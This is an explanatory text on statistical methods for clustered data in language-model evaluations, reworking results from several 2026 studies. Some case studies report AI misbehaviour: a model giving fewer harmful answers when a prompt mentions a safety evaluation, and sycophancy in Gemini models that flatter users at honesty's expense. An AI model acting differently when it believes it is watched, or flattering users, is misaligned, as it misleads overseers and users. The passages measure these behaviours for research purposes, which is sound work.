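*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) uses this formula to study how misleading passages affect models' answers. Its 959 questions form 489 clusters of very different sizes. The 400 questions about minimum wages make up only 44 clusters, one for each state or district, while each of the 192 questions about ambiguous names is its own cluster. The paper also repeats the analysis with 132 larger groups that link questions with shared documents or answer options. The interval for one small effect of passage order, 0.89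 percentage points, was 0.33 to 1.55 with the original clusters but included zero with the larger groups.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resamples the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, in the same way. Its code includes two checks that would suit any implementation. The standard error must stay above zero when all questions within a subject have the same score but subjects differ, and the result must match the ordinary formula when each subject contains only one question.

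Comparisons between models should also use the same draws for each model, as Wang and colleagues do across all models and conditions and Liu and Peng do when calculating the difference between two systems. Suppose a second model gives two fewer "yes" answers than the first in each of the ten invented domains. The difference is then 10 points whichever domains are drawn, so shared draws correctly give it a standard error of zero. Separate draws would give a standard error of 9 points, because the variation that the models share would no longer cancel out.

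The bootstrap also works for statistics that have no simple standard error, because the analyst recalculates the whole statistic in step 3. Anglin used it for F1, which combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro to see how uncertain a design effect is. For the third- and fourth-ranked models, the estimate was 1.19, and the middle 90% of resamples ran from 1.00 to 1.64.

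*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies the method to a ranking. It compares research ideas by different language models in 1,200 pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a score for each competitor. The pairs come in 200 groups of six, because each group compares four proposals with one another. Resampling whole groups and refitting the model each time gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the correlation made the scores less precise but did not put the order in doubt.

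### From time series to speech recognition

The word "block" comes from time-series analysis, where it means a run of consecutive observations. To resample a record of daily temperatures, in which neighbouring days are alike, the analyst cuts the record into runs of consecutive days and draws whole runs. Shorter runs break up more of the dependence between days, but longer runs leave fewer to draw, so the choice of length is a compromise. In a domain-block bootstrap, the blocks are the domains already set by the study's design. The analyst therefore has no length to choose, and the order of probes within a domain does not matter.

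Liu and Peng borrowed the idea from time series, but their "blockwise bootstrap" resamples whole speakers or conversations, so it is a cluster bootstrap. They compared speech-recognition systems by word error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of words. In their simulation, two systems with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% transcribed 3,000 utterances of 100 words each, with errors correlated within blocks of 5 or 30 utterances. They simulated each setting 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true difference.

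| Correlation setting | Blocks of 5: single utterances | Blocks of 5: whole blocks | Blocks of 30: single utterances | Blocks of 30: whole blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 94.3% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 86.2% | 94.9% | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 76.9% | 94.0% | 41.2% | 95.9% |

These figures closely match the design effect formula. For blocks of 30 and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 12.6, so intervals from single utterances should contain the true difference 42% of the time. Resampling whole blocks worked in every setting, but every setting had at least 100 blocks, so the simulation doesn't show how the method performs with ten.

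The block bootstrap also assumes that the blocks are independent, which may not have been true of Liu and Peng's real recordings. In one data set of meetings, they treated each speaker in each meeting as a block. Some sessions consisted of four meetings, so the same person probably appeared in several blocks. Even so, resampling blocks more than doubled the standard error for that data set, from 0.067 to 0.153 percentage points.

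### A simulation of conversation turns

Schessl's simulation is closer to current work on language models. It copies the structure of 202 real conversations, which range from 5 to 507 pairs of turns and contain 11,639 pairs in total. Each pair has a yes/no label, such as whether the reply is manipulative, and a numerical score. The simulated labels and scores are unrelated, but each tends to persist from one turn to the next. Schessl tried 60 combinations of persistence level and label-generation method, created 5,000 data sets for each, and tested the correlation between label and score at the 5% level.

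| Test | False positives across the 60 combinations |
|---|---|
| Treating all turns as independent | Up to 70.6% |
| Effective sample size based on persistence | Up to 52.0% |
| Resampling whole conversations, percentile p | 4.7% to 6.3% |
| t-test with standard errors clustered by conversation | 4.6% to 6.4% |

Treating turns as independent produced many false positives when both the label and the score persisted from turn to turn, but was harmless when either did not. The effective sample size failed partly because short conversations lead to underestimates of persistence. When the true correlation between consecutive scores was 0.9, the average estimate was about 0.75. Resampling conversations avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating persistence.

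The clustered t-test did equally well, so these results support treating the conversation as the unit more than they support the bootstrap itself. The simulated conversations were independent of one another, but those in the real collection may not be, because one of four users supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs. If that person's conversations resemble each other, resampling conversations will still understate the uncertainty about users in general.

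### Software

An analyst can write the basic algorithm in a few lines of code, and packages now cover the common cases. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads a table with one row per test item. Its *cluster_ci* function resamples whole clusters to produce an interval. Its *compare* function runs a "null-shifted" test of the difference between two models, which gives the recentred p-value described above.

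The *compare* function treats each item as a separate observation, so giving it 200 correlated probes would repeat the original error. If the domains are equal in size, the analyst can average the scores within each domain and enter the ten averages as items. The bootstrap test then resamples domains.

Chandrahas checked most of the library's routines against established software or complete enumeration. The check on bootstrap intervals was a simulation with 200 trials, which can measure how often a 95% interval contains the true value only to within about 3 percentage points. This is precise enough to catch a serious programming error, but not the moderate shortfall in that rate typical of bootstrap intervals with few clusters.

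## Tests when there are only a few domains

Suppose the researcher had written probes for only the first five domains of the invented data, where the model said "yes" to between 13 and 19 of the 20 probes in each domain, or 79% overall. The percentile bootstrap calculates a p-value by counting the resamples that reach the null value of 50%. None can, because every resample is an average of domains at 65% or more. With 9,999 resamples, p is 2/10,000, or 0.0002, and more resamples would make it smaller.

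A sign-flip test on the same five domains gives p = 0.0625. The domains exceed the 10 "yes" answers expected under the null hypothesis by 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3, a total of 29. If a domain is as likely to fall a given distance below 50% as above it, all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs for these deviations are equally likely. Only two combinations, all plus and all minus, give a total at least as far from zero as 29, so p is 2/32.

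The size of the deviations makes no difference here. Five domains at 51% would give 0.0625, and so would five at 100%. With G domains, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

p_min = 2/2^G

With six domains, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.031, so six is the fewest that can reach the 0.05 level, and all six must lie on the same side of 50%. If even the domain with the smallest deviation is on the other side, p is at least 4/64, or 0.0625. Reaching 0.01 takes at least eight domains, and 0.001 takes eleven. A one-sided test can reach 0.031 with five domains, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the answers.

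The sign-flip result is more believable than the bootstrap's. If domains are equally likely to fall on either side of 50%, five of them will all land on the same side 6.25% of the time by chance. Each time that happens, the percentile bootstrap reports a p-value near zero, so it gives false positives at least 6% of the time even at the 0.001 level. At the 0.05 level, its false-positive rate with five domains is about 15% if domain rates are roughly normally distributed. In the invented data, five domains picked at random from the ten have about a one in twelve chance of all being above 50%, which would give a bootstrap p-value near zero even though the full set gives only weak evidence.

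Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, bootstraps over five clusters, each a data set, to compare methods of predicting how well a rule for allocating treatments would work. Li warns that one of the five is so noisy that the number of informative data sets is closer to four.

### Tests on domain averages

With few domains, the simplest safe approach is to reduce each domain to one number and test those numbers. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much of the information in the data they use.

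| Test | p, all ten domains | p, first five domains | Main assumption besides independent domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.07 | 0.0002 | There are enough domains for resamples to imitate new ones |
| t-test | 0.11 | 0.006 | Domain averages are roughly normal |
| Sign-flip test | 0.13 | 0.0625 | Domain averages are symmetric around the null value |
| Sign test | 0.34 | 0.0625 | None, but the claim is about the median domain |

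The earlier calculation, which treats each domain's share as one observation, is a t-test. It uses Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten domains.

For the sign-flip test, the ten deviations are 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −5, which add up to 24. Of the 1,024 combinations of signs, 67 give a total of 24 or more and another 67 give −24 or less, so p is 134/1,024, or 0.13.

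The sign test counts only how many domains lie above 50%. If each of ten domains were equally likely to fall above or below 50%, seven or more, or three or fewer, would lie above it 34% of the time. The test works for any shape of distribution, but it ignores that the domains above 50% tend to be further from it than those below, so it can easily miss a real effect. It also tests a slightly different hypothesis, that the behaviour occurs more than half the time in a typical domain.

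The t-test and the sign-flip test give almost the same p-value on ten domains, but their p-values differ by a factor of eleven on five. The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes a shape for the distribution and extrapolates into its tail. Five domains are too few to check that shape. If a researcher has a good reason to expect similar rates in all domains, the t-test's 0.006 is a fair summary. Otherwise, it depends heavily on the assumed shape, and the researcher should also report the sign-flip test's 0.0625.

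### Symmetry and random assignment

The sign-flip test is exact only if the deviations are symmetric. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 55% of the time in nine-tenths of all domains and 5% of the time in the rest, so the average over domains is 50%. If an evaluator draws six domains and measures each rate precisely, there is about a 53% chance that all six will be at 55%. The sign-flip test will then wrongly reject an average of 50% at the 0.05 level. The t-test will too, because six nearly identical rates give a tiny standard error, and no test can correct for a kind of domain that is missing from the sample.

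The sign-flip test's symmetry assumption is a particular problem for rare behaviours. If the null rate is 2%, a domain's rate can be at most 2 percentage points below it but could be 50 points above. The test is therefore better suited to null rates near 50% and to comparisons between two conditions.

When comparing two conditions, an evaluator can guarantee the symmetry by assigning them at random within each block. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether language models turn a written theory into more similar programs when the theory appears as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots each. In each block, a random bit published by NIST, the US standards agency, decided which slot got the instructions and which got the prose. If the format has no effect, swapping the two labels in a block only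 reverses the sign of that block's difference. Panossian recalculated the result for all 65,536 possible assignments. The p-value was the share of assignments whose result was at least as favourable to the hypothesis as the actual one.

This test needs no assumption about the distribution of results, because the random bits create the symmetry. It requires that the answers in one slot don't depend on the format in another, which Panossian supports by sending every request separately with no shared history. The conclusion also covers only those 16 blocks. The study's hypothesis failed by the rules fixed in advance, and the smallest p-value among the ten tests in the first of its two stages was 0.059. An evaluator comparing two system prompts could use the same design by writing two matched sets of probes per domain and flipping a coin to decide which set gets which prompt.

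### The wild cluster bootstrap

Many studies estimate an effect by regression, with adjustments for the model, the language and so on, and then there may be no single number per domain to test. Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap in this situation, a method that Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008. It keeps every domain in every resample and changes the signs of the errors instead:

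1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest fixed at its null value, and record each answer's residual, the difference between its score and the prediction.
2. Flip a coin for each domain. On tails, reverse the signs of all the residuals in that domain.
3. Add the residuals back to the predictions to create a new set of scores.
4. Fit the full regression to the new scores and calculate the t statistic with clustered standard errors.
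5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of t statistics at least as far from zero as the original one.

All the residuals in a domain change sign together, so the new scores keep the correlation within each domain. Step 1 fixes the effect at its null value, so the resamples are generated as if there were no effect, unlike those of the percentile bootstrap.

In the invented data, the prediction under the null hypothesis is 0.5 for every probe, so reversing a domain's residuals swaps "yes" and "no". The first domain then has one "yes" instead of 19. For domains of equal size, this is equivalent to the sign-flip test, because changing signs leaves the sum of the squared deviations the same, and a larger total therefore always gives a larger t statistic. Running through all 1,024 combinations again gives a p-value of 0.13. The lower limit is also the same, so with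 five domains this version of the wild bootstrap can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend the version that fixes the effect at its null value as one of the methods to use in most cases. They say that in regressions it typically performs better than resampling whole clusters, although resampling works with more kinds of model.

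*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the correction is with a moderate number of clusters. The researchers asked eight language models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, such as engineering or caring for elderly relatives. They also asked the models to write scripts about a person doing the same task, and recorded the main character's gender. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the scripts were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers.

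The regression used 37,707 responses, but Kazemi and colleagues clustered the standard errors by task, which gave 22 clusters. The usual formula gave a p-value of 0.0002. They then ran the wild cluster bootstrap with 4,999 resamples, because simulation studies typically recommend a correction when there are fewer than 30 clusters. The p-value rose to 0.0018, meaning about nine resamples were as extreme as the real result.

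Most of the ninefold increase in the p-value comes from the choice of reference distribution. Comparing the original t statistic of −3.69 with Student's t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom, instead of the normal distribution, gives a p-value of about 0.0014. With this many clusters of similar importance, using a t distribution makes most of the correction that the wild bootstrap makes, and it takes no programming.

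The correction mattered more in one of the study's checks, where Kazemi and colleagues merged the five possible scores for direct answers into three to match the scripts. The shift fell to 0.54 points, with a p-value of 0.044 from the ordinary test and 0.053 from the wild bootstrap. They treat the five-point result as the main one and the three-point result as a conservative lower bound. The evidence for some shift is still good, but its strength depends more on how they scored the answers than on which of these two tests they used.

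A t-test on the 22 shifts in the published task averages gives a p-value of about 0.003, consistent with the wild bootstrap. The sign test gives 0.13, because only 15 of the 22 tasks shifted towards men. The other seven shifted slightly the other way, and the models already described all seven as mostly male when asked directly. The data therefore give much stronger evidence that the average shift is towards men than that most tasks shift that way.

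### The effective number of clusters

A count of domains can be misleading when one of them holds most of the probes. A common measure is the effective number of clusters,

K_eff = (Σ n_c)² / Σ n_c²

where n_c is the number of probes in domain c. If ten domains are equal in size, K_eff is 10. With five domains of 10 probes and five of 30 it is 8. With nine domains of 10 and one of 110 it drops to 3.1. (This is the total number of probes divided by the weighted average size m* in the design effect formula.) A clustered standard error for that last data set is about as unreliable as one from three equal domains. Comparing it with a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom would be too optimistic. A cautious analyst might use two, which raises the cutoff for significance at the 0.05 level from 2.3 standard errors to 4.3.

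Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real data in *ChainCheck*, which studied whether language models can tell when a set of documents no longer contains the chain of facts needed to answer a question. They broke each chain by replacing a name in one document, so a model might notice the edit without following the chain. Their "selectivity" measure is positive if a model reacts more strongly to the broken chain than to an edit that leaves the chain intact.

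Many of the test questions shared documents, so Han and colleagues grouped them. One data set had 220 records in 52 groups, equivalent to about 18 groups of equal size (K_eff). Another had 436 records in 30 groups, but its K_eff was below 2 because one group held 76% of the records.

For the real names in the first data set, resampling single records gave an interval of 0.025 to 0.262 for one model's selectivity. Resampling groups widened it to between −0.089 and 0.341, which includes zero. On the second data set, resampling groups gave an interval of 0.054 to 0.255. This interval excludes zero, but it mostly reflects agreement among the related questions in one dominant group. About 64% of the resamples contain that group at least once, and in those resamples its records largely determine the result.

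Han and colleagues call a clustered interval informative only if K_eff is at least 20, there are at least 20 groups, and no group holds more than half of the records. Neither data set met all three criteria, so they treated none of the intervals as decisive. They later tested the same model on 2,276 pairs from a third source, where the clustered intervals did meet the criteria. The interval, from −0.007 to 0.042, included zero, so the earlier finding did not replicate.

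Most of the rule was chosen after the results were known, and its threshold of 20 is not a natural boundary. A study with ten equal domains would always fail the rule, even though a t-test on the ten domain averages works well if those averages are roughly normal. The threshold makes more sense for percentile bootstrap intervals, which do not adjust for a small number of domains.

K_eff also measures only size. Two domains with the same number of probes can have very different effects on the result, especially if the behaviour occurs in only one of them. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend calculating the estimate again with each cluster left out in turn and reporting how much it changes. The same figures give a more cautious standard error, called the jackknife:

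SE_jackknife = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ_c (p̂_(c) − p̂)² )

Here p̂ is the estimate from all the data and p̂_(c) is the estimate without domain c. For the ten equal domains in the invented data, the formula gives 0.068 again. The two methods differ when domains are unequal or the regression is more complicated. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations suggest that the jackknife version typically gives the most reliable tests, although it sometimes rejects too rarely.

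Clustering by template instead of domain can give more clusters, but it doesn't fix a shortage of domains because it ignores the correlation between templates that share a domain. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustering at too fine a level generally causes serious over-rejection, which gets worse as the sample grows while the number of clusters stays the same. Tests for the right level exist, but using one to choose the level adds false positives because the test will sometimes miss a real correlation.

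### Twenty items and a rare behaviour

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* shows what can go wrong with clusters of equal size. It tested whether training the base OLMo-3 model to follow instructions changed how it reacts to a prompt that mentions a safety evaluation, and gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.18 for the same effect. Compared with a neutral prompt, mentioning an evaluation raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6 points in the base model and lowered it by about 3 points in the trained one.

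The study kept the regression's p-value of 0.025 because the bootstrap's standard errors were erratic, but a quarter of the resamples gave a standard error of 0.73 or more, compared with 0.44 in the original analysis. With a standard error of 0.73, the same effect would be far from significant. The original standard error depends just as much on which 20 items the study happened to include.

The trained model's harmful answers were also concentrated in one item, which produced 29 of the 48. About 36% of resamples leave that item out. The formula for K_eff gives 20 here because every item has the same number of answers, but far fewer items provide information about harmful behaviour.

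The p-value of 0.025 is also not adjusted for having only 20 clusters. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would give 0.037. For refusals, which were common and for which the bootstrap worked well, using the t distribution raises the p-value from 0.050 to 0.065, close to the bootstrap's 0.062. The effect on harmful answers is plausible, and the evidence for it is suggestive. The effect kept its sign in nearly all resamples, but this is weak support when so few items provide information.

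A simpler analysis that avoids the unstable regression would subtract the base model's change in harmful answers from the trained model's for each item, then apply a sign-flip test to the 20 differences. Items with no harmful answers would have a difference of zero, and the test would remain valid if the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

The study used an item-level test for its main comparison within the trained model. Mentioning an evaluation instead of a live user reduced harmful answers from 20 to 10 out of 280. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a sign-flip test on the ranks of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.024. No item had more harmful answers when an evaluation was mentioned, which the paper calls "the strongest possible directional concordance at this sample size".

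Of the 20 items, 14 showed no difference. Reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so only the other six items affect the test, and its smallest possible exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The reported 0.024 is lower, so it is probably a normal approximation. The result is still significant at the 0.05 level, but one more item in the opposite direction would probably have made it non-significant.

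### Hierarchical Bayesian models

All the tests so far estimate the variation between domains from the data alone, which is difficult with five or ten. A Bayesian model adds prior assumptions about how much domains tend to vary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this approach for small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are roughly normal.)

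Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on simulated benchmarks with a known true rate. For clustered questions, the simulation draws an overall rate θ uniformly from 0 to 1 and a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The answers in each cluster then follow the beta-binomial model described earlier, with cluster rates that average θ and vary more when d is small. The comparison used 100 values of θ, with 200 data sets for each of four sample sizes from 3 to 100, and measured how often each method's interval contained θ.

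In small samples, intervals contained θ too rarely, whether or not the standard errors were clustered. Even in the easier case of 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained θ only 92.5% of the time. Clustering the standard error is therefore not enough when data are scarce. Part of the shortfall is easy to fix, because the clustered intervals used the normal distribution and made no adjustment for the number of clusters. With ten equal domains and roughly normal averages, these two choices alone reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 90%.

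The Bayesian alternative uses the same model as the simulation. It draws many pairs of θ and d from their prior distributions and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in each cluster. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. Of the methods compared, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

That success was almost guaranteed, because the priors in the analysis were the same distributions that generated the data. When true values come from the prior, 95% Bayesian intervals must contain them 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the best performance requires knowing the true prior, which is rarely possible. They also simulated models that did better or worse than the uniform prior for θ implies, and report that Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the standard methods.

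The prior for d deserves more attention than the one for θ, since it determines how strongly answers in a cluster are correlated. In this model

ρ = 1/(1 + d)

so an exponential prior with mean 1 puts the median ρ at 0.59. It gives only an 8% chance that ρ is below 0.28, the value implied by Miller's figures for the mathematics benchmark MGSM, and a 0.3% chance that it is below the 0.15 in the invented data. This prior is far from neutral about clustering. With hundreds of clusters the data would outweigh it, but with five or ten it has a large influence.

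On the invented data, the model estimates ρ at about 0.25 instead of 0.15, and its 95% interval for the "yes" rate is roughly 45% to 76%. This is close to the t interval of 47% to 77%, but a prior that favoured small values of ρ would give a narrower Bayesian interval from the same answers. Researchers who use such a model should therefore also report the result under at least one other prior for ρ, preferably one based on similar benchmarks.

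A t-test on cluster averages is available in every statistics package and handles ten domains reasonably well. The wild cluster bootstrap is standard in economics, and survey statisticians have had the Korn–Graubard interval for clustered proportions since 1998. Bowyer and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, to their knowledge, "there are no readily available frequentist methods" tailored to clustered data of this kind. They did try t-based intervals for comparing two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but they rejected the intervals as too wide to be useful with very few questions.

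The case for the Bayesian model is better when a behaviour is very rare or nearly universal. If every domain has a rate of 0%, the t-test has a standard error of zero and the wild bootstrap has nothing to estimate variation from, but the Bayesian model still gives an interval of sensible width. The simulation produces many such cases, since a small d pushes cluster rates towards 0% or 100%. However, the data then contain no information about ρ, so the upper limit depends even more on the prior.

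HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. These models can include several levels, such as questions within domains, and can estimate the effects of different language models or prompts. The analyst must choose which quantities may vary between clusters, and a wrong choice can make the interval too narrow.

The evaluation-context study, for example, fitted a Bayesian model in addition to the regression and the bootstrap. In this model, each item has its own baseline rate of harmful answers. The 95% interval for the effect of training ran from −1.80 to −0.51 on the log-odds scale, narrower than the regression's −1.85 to −0.13. The paper attributes the narrower interval partly to an approximation that underestimates the tails and partly to the Bayesian model's stronger assumptions.

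One of those assumptions is that the framing effect is the same for every item. MacKinnon and colleagues explain why this matters in the related case of regressions with a separate baseline for each cluster. The baselines remove all the correlation within a cluster only if whatever the cluster's members share affects each of them equally. If the word "evaluation" changes the answers to some items but not others, answers to the same item remain correlated even with the baselines included. The statistical model then overstates how much independent evidence those answers provide about the framing effect, which is the same error the binomial test makes. Letting the effect vary between items would fix this, but with only 20 items and 48 harmful answers from the trained model, the estimate of how much it varies would depend heavily on the prior.

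## What the corrections did to reported results

Correcting for clusters weakened the evidence in the two studies with about 20 clusters but did not fully overturn either result. Six other studies of language models give enough detail to show what a correction changed. In two of them a claim failed, in two the claim held with less precision, and in two only some results held. The strength of the correlation explains less of these differences than one might expect.

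### A gain that held in one lineage of four

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, can improve by training on problems it sets itself. The model wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print, and an interpreter ran them to get the correct answers. Programs whose output the model predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts went into a growing pool. In each of three rounds, Schröder trained a new version of the model on the whole pool. Four repetitions of this procedure, called lineages, differed only in their random seed.

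Software generated the exam's 889 programs from 25 templates, about 36 per template. To compare a version with its predecessor, Schröder counted the programs that only the new version got right and those that only the old one got right, then applied a one-sided sign test (a binomial test with q = ½). The rule set in advance required all three rounds to pass at the 0.05 level in at least three of the four lineages. All twelve tests passed, and the largest p-value was 0.0015.

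Schröder also calculated standard errors clustered by template and used a t distribution with 24 degrees of freedom. The first two rounds still showed a gain in every lineage, but in the third round the 95% interval excluded zero in only one lineage. The published counts and interval bounds imply the design effects and clustered p-values below.

| Lineage | Programs gained and lost in round three | Sign test, one-sided p | Design effect | Clustered, one-sided p |
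|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 and 39 | 0.0000015 | 9.2 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 99 and 55 | 0.0002 | 5.7 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 95 and 23 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 4.9 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 67 and 36 | 0.0015 | 3.2 | 0.049 |

With one-sided tests a second lineage just passes, but the rule required three. The sign test makes the evidence from lineage 1 look about a thousand times stronger than that from lineage 4, yet only lineage 4 passes after clustering. The gain in lineage 1 was larger but much less even across templates. An uncorrected p-value is therefore a poor guide to which results will remain significant after correction.

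Schröder then tested the same versions on a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates. The third round added an average of 2.9 percentage points across the lineages, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 5.0 that accounts for variation between templates and between lineages. The gain was therefore probably real, although the first exam gave only weak evidence of it once clustering was taken into account.

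The first round did worse. On the original exam, its sign tests had p-values below 10⁻²¹, and its gains remained significant after clustering in all four lineages. On the fresh exam, it added only 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.3. Schröder had chosen the original programs because the untrained model failed them, so that model's score had almost no room to fall, and even random changes would tend to raise it. Clustering corrects the standard error but doesn't remove this selection bias.

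Results vary with the training seed as well as the templates. Schröder retrained the final version of each lineage on identical data with a different seed. One retrained version and its original disagreed on 144 programs of the fresh exam, split 87 to 57 (sign-test p = 0.0077). The difference between those two versions may be genuine, but it comes from the seed, not the training method. For a claim about the method, the unit of analysis is the lineage, and even four successes in four lineages give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625.

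The choice of resampling unit also determined the outcome of another comparison. The three-round procedure reached 16.7% on the fresh exam, while a single round of training on the same number of programs, all proposed by the untrained model, reached 14.6%. Resampling templates alone gives an interval of 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points for the difference. Resampling both templates and lineages gives −0.2 to 4.6, which includes zero. Schröder had registered this second analysis in advance, so the official result is inconclusive.

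### How much 5,180 questions are worth

The claim that failed in *DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance benchmark, was an appendix's statement that the top-ranked model's advantage was statistically distinguishable. A Bradley–Terry ranking gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 1727, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1698 and GPT-5.4 1692. The intervals behind the claim came from resampling individual questions, although 5,180 questions about choosing the right repair come from only 118 rules.

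A t-test on the averages for each rule gives a p-value of 0.51 for the difference between the top two models. No comparison among the four closest models reaches the 0.05 level, and the main text concludes that the leaders are inseparable. The published figures imply that the top model's lead of a little under one point has a standard error of about 0.6 points when calculated by question and 1.3 points when calculated by rule.

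The claim had problems besides clustering. Even a t-test that treats all 5,180 questions as independent gives a p-value of 0.15. The intervals for the first two places in the ranking, 1711 to 1742 and 1684 to 1714, also overlap slightly, although the appendix describes them as separate.

The benchmark's main correction is probably too large for the accuracy of a single model. It uses a ρ of about 0.90, which leaves between 127 and 133 effective questions and widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. But the intervals the paper calculates directly from the 118 rule averages are only about ±4.1 points, or 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones. That ratio corresponds to a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and roughly 500 effective questions.

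Two other figures support the lower value. A model's accuracy varies between rules with a standard deviation of about 22 points, which also implies a ρ between 0.2 and 0.25. If ρ were 0.90, a model would get all or none of the questions right for most rules, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs.

The 0.90 is probably the reliability of a rule's average, meaning the share of the variation between rule averages that is not sampling noise:

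Reliability = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 44 questions per rule and a ρ of 0.2, this is 0.92. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both compare variation between clusters with variation within them. An analyst can catch the mistake by comparing the corrected interval with one calculated from cluster averages, since the two should be about equally wide. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion about the leaders, because the t-test on rule averages doesn't use ρ.

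### Results that kept their direction

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, in three generations of Google's Gemini models. Eight models answered 350 prompts, such as demands for praise or arguments with a false premise, under three sets of system instructions. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models tested. It scored the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Without protective instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in Gemini 3.0.

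Keough's main tests treat all the responses as independent, although each prompt appears about 25 times. Keough acknowledges this and reports a ρ of 0.171. The design effect is 5.15, so the responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Keough estimates that the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

The main finding still clearly holds after the correction. The increase of 0.74 points between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 had an interval of 0.64 to 0.85, and making it 2.3 times as wide gives about 0.5 to 1.0. Keough also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations within each prompt and so treats the prompt as the unit. Its p-value is about 10⁻⁵³, while the original test statistic implies about 10⁻⁶⁴, but the difference has no practical effect here.

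The factor of 2.3 applies to the average of all 8,830 responses and is too large for most of the paper's other intervals. A single generation has only seven to nine responses per prompt, so at the same ρ its standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. A comparison between generations may need even less correction, because every generation received the same prompts and differences between prompts largely cancel.

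Clustering by prompt may not account for all the correlation, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prompts from ten examples in each of seven categories, and prompts within a category may get similar reactions. Gemini 2.5 deteriorated much more in one category than in the others. When users demanded praise, the share of responses that counted as a refusal or correction fell from 72% to 43%. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 was more sycophantic is very strong for the seven categories taken together, but weaker for kinds of flattery that Keough did not test.

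The correction was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong*. Resampling whole groups of six comparisons widened the intervals slightly but did not change the ranking of four language models by their research ideas. The wider intervals correspond to design effects of only 1.2 to 1.6, because correlation within groups as small as six adds little variance.

Any two models are also compared only once in each group, so a binomial test on their head-to-head record isn't affected by correlation within groups. For the top two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that record was 90 wins to 38, which gives a p-value below 0.0001.

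The order of the top two models depends more on how the analyst treats the 72 undecided comparisons between them than on which unit the bootstrap resamples. In those comparisons, the judge, another language model, gave a tie or changed its verdict when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. If all 72 went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would lead by 110 to 90. That is an extreme assumption, however, and a second judge model produced the same ranking as the first.

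### Results that partly held

In the GSM-Symbolic retest, Długosz and colleagues first fitted each regression once and used its standard errors. With this method, 10 of the 20 models showed a significant change between the original problems and their variants. When they resampled whole templates instead, only 8 did, and one of the two results that lost significance had come from a faulty fit.

The variants tend to contain larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. Adjusting the regression for this eliminated more significant results than the change of method did, and the change in performance remained significant in only four of the eight models.

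Clustering does not explain why the other 12 models showed no significant change. Each template has 50 variants but only one original problem, so precision depends mainly on the 100 originals. For a model with 75% accuracy, a drop would have to be about 9 points to be significant in an ordinary comparison of the 100 originals with the 5,000 variants. Comparing each original with its own variants removes differences in difficulty between templates. If those differences account for half the variance, a drop of about 6 points is enough, so accounting for templates can make a test more sensitive as well as more valid.

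The original study reported drops across 25 models, all of which answered the same questions. If the variants were slightly harder, most scores would fall together. The agreement between models would then add little evidence about reasoning, so it could not make up for a lack of individually significant drops.

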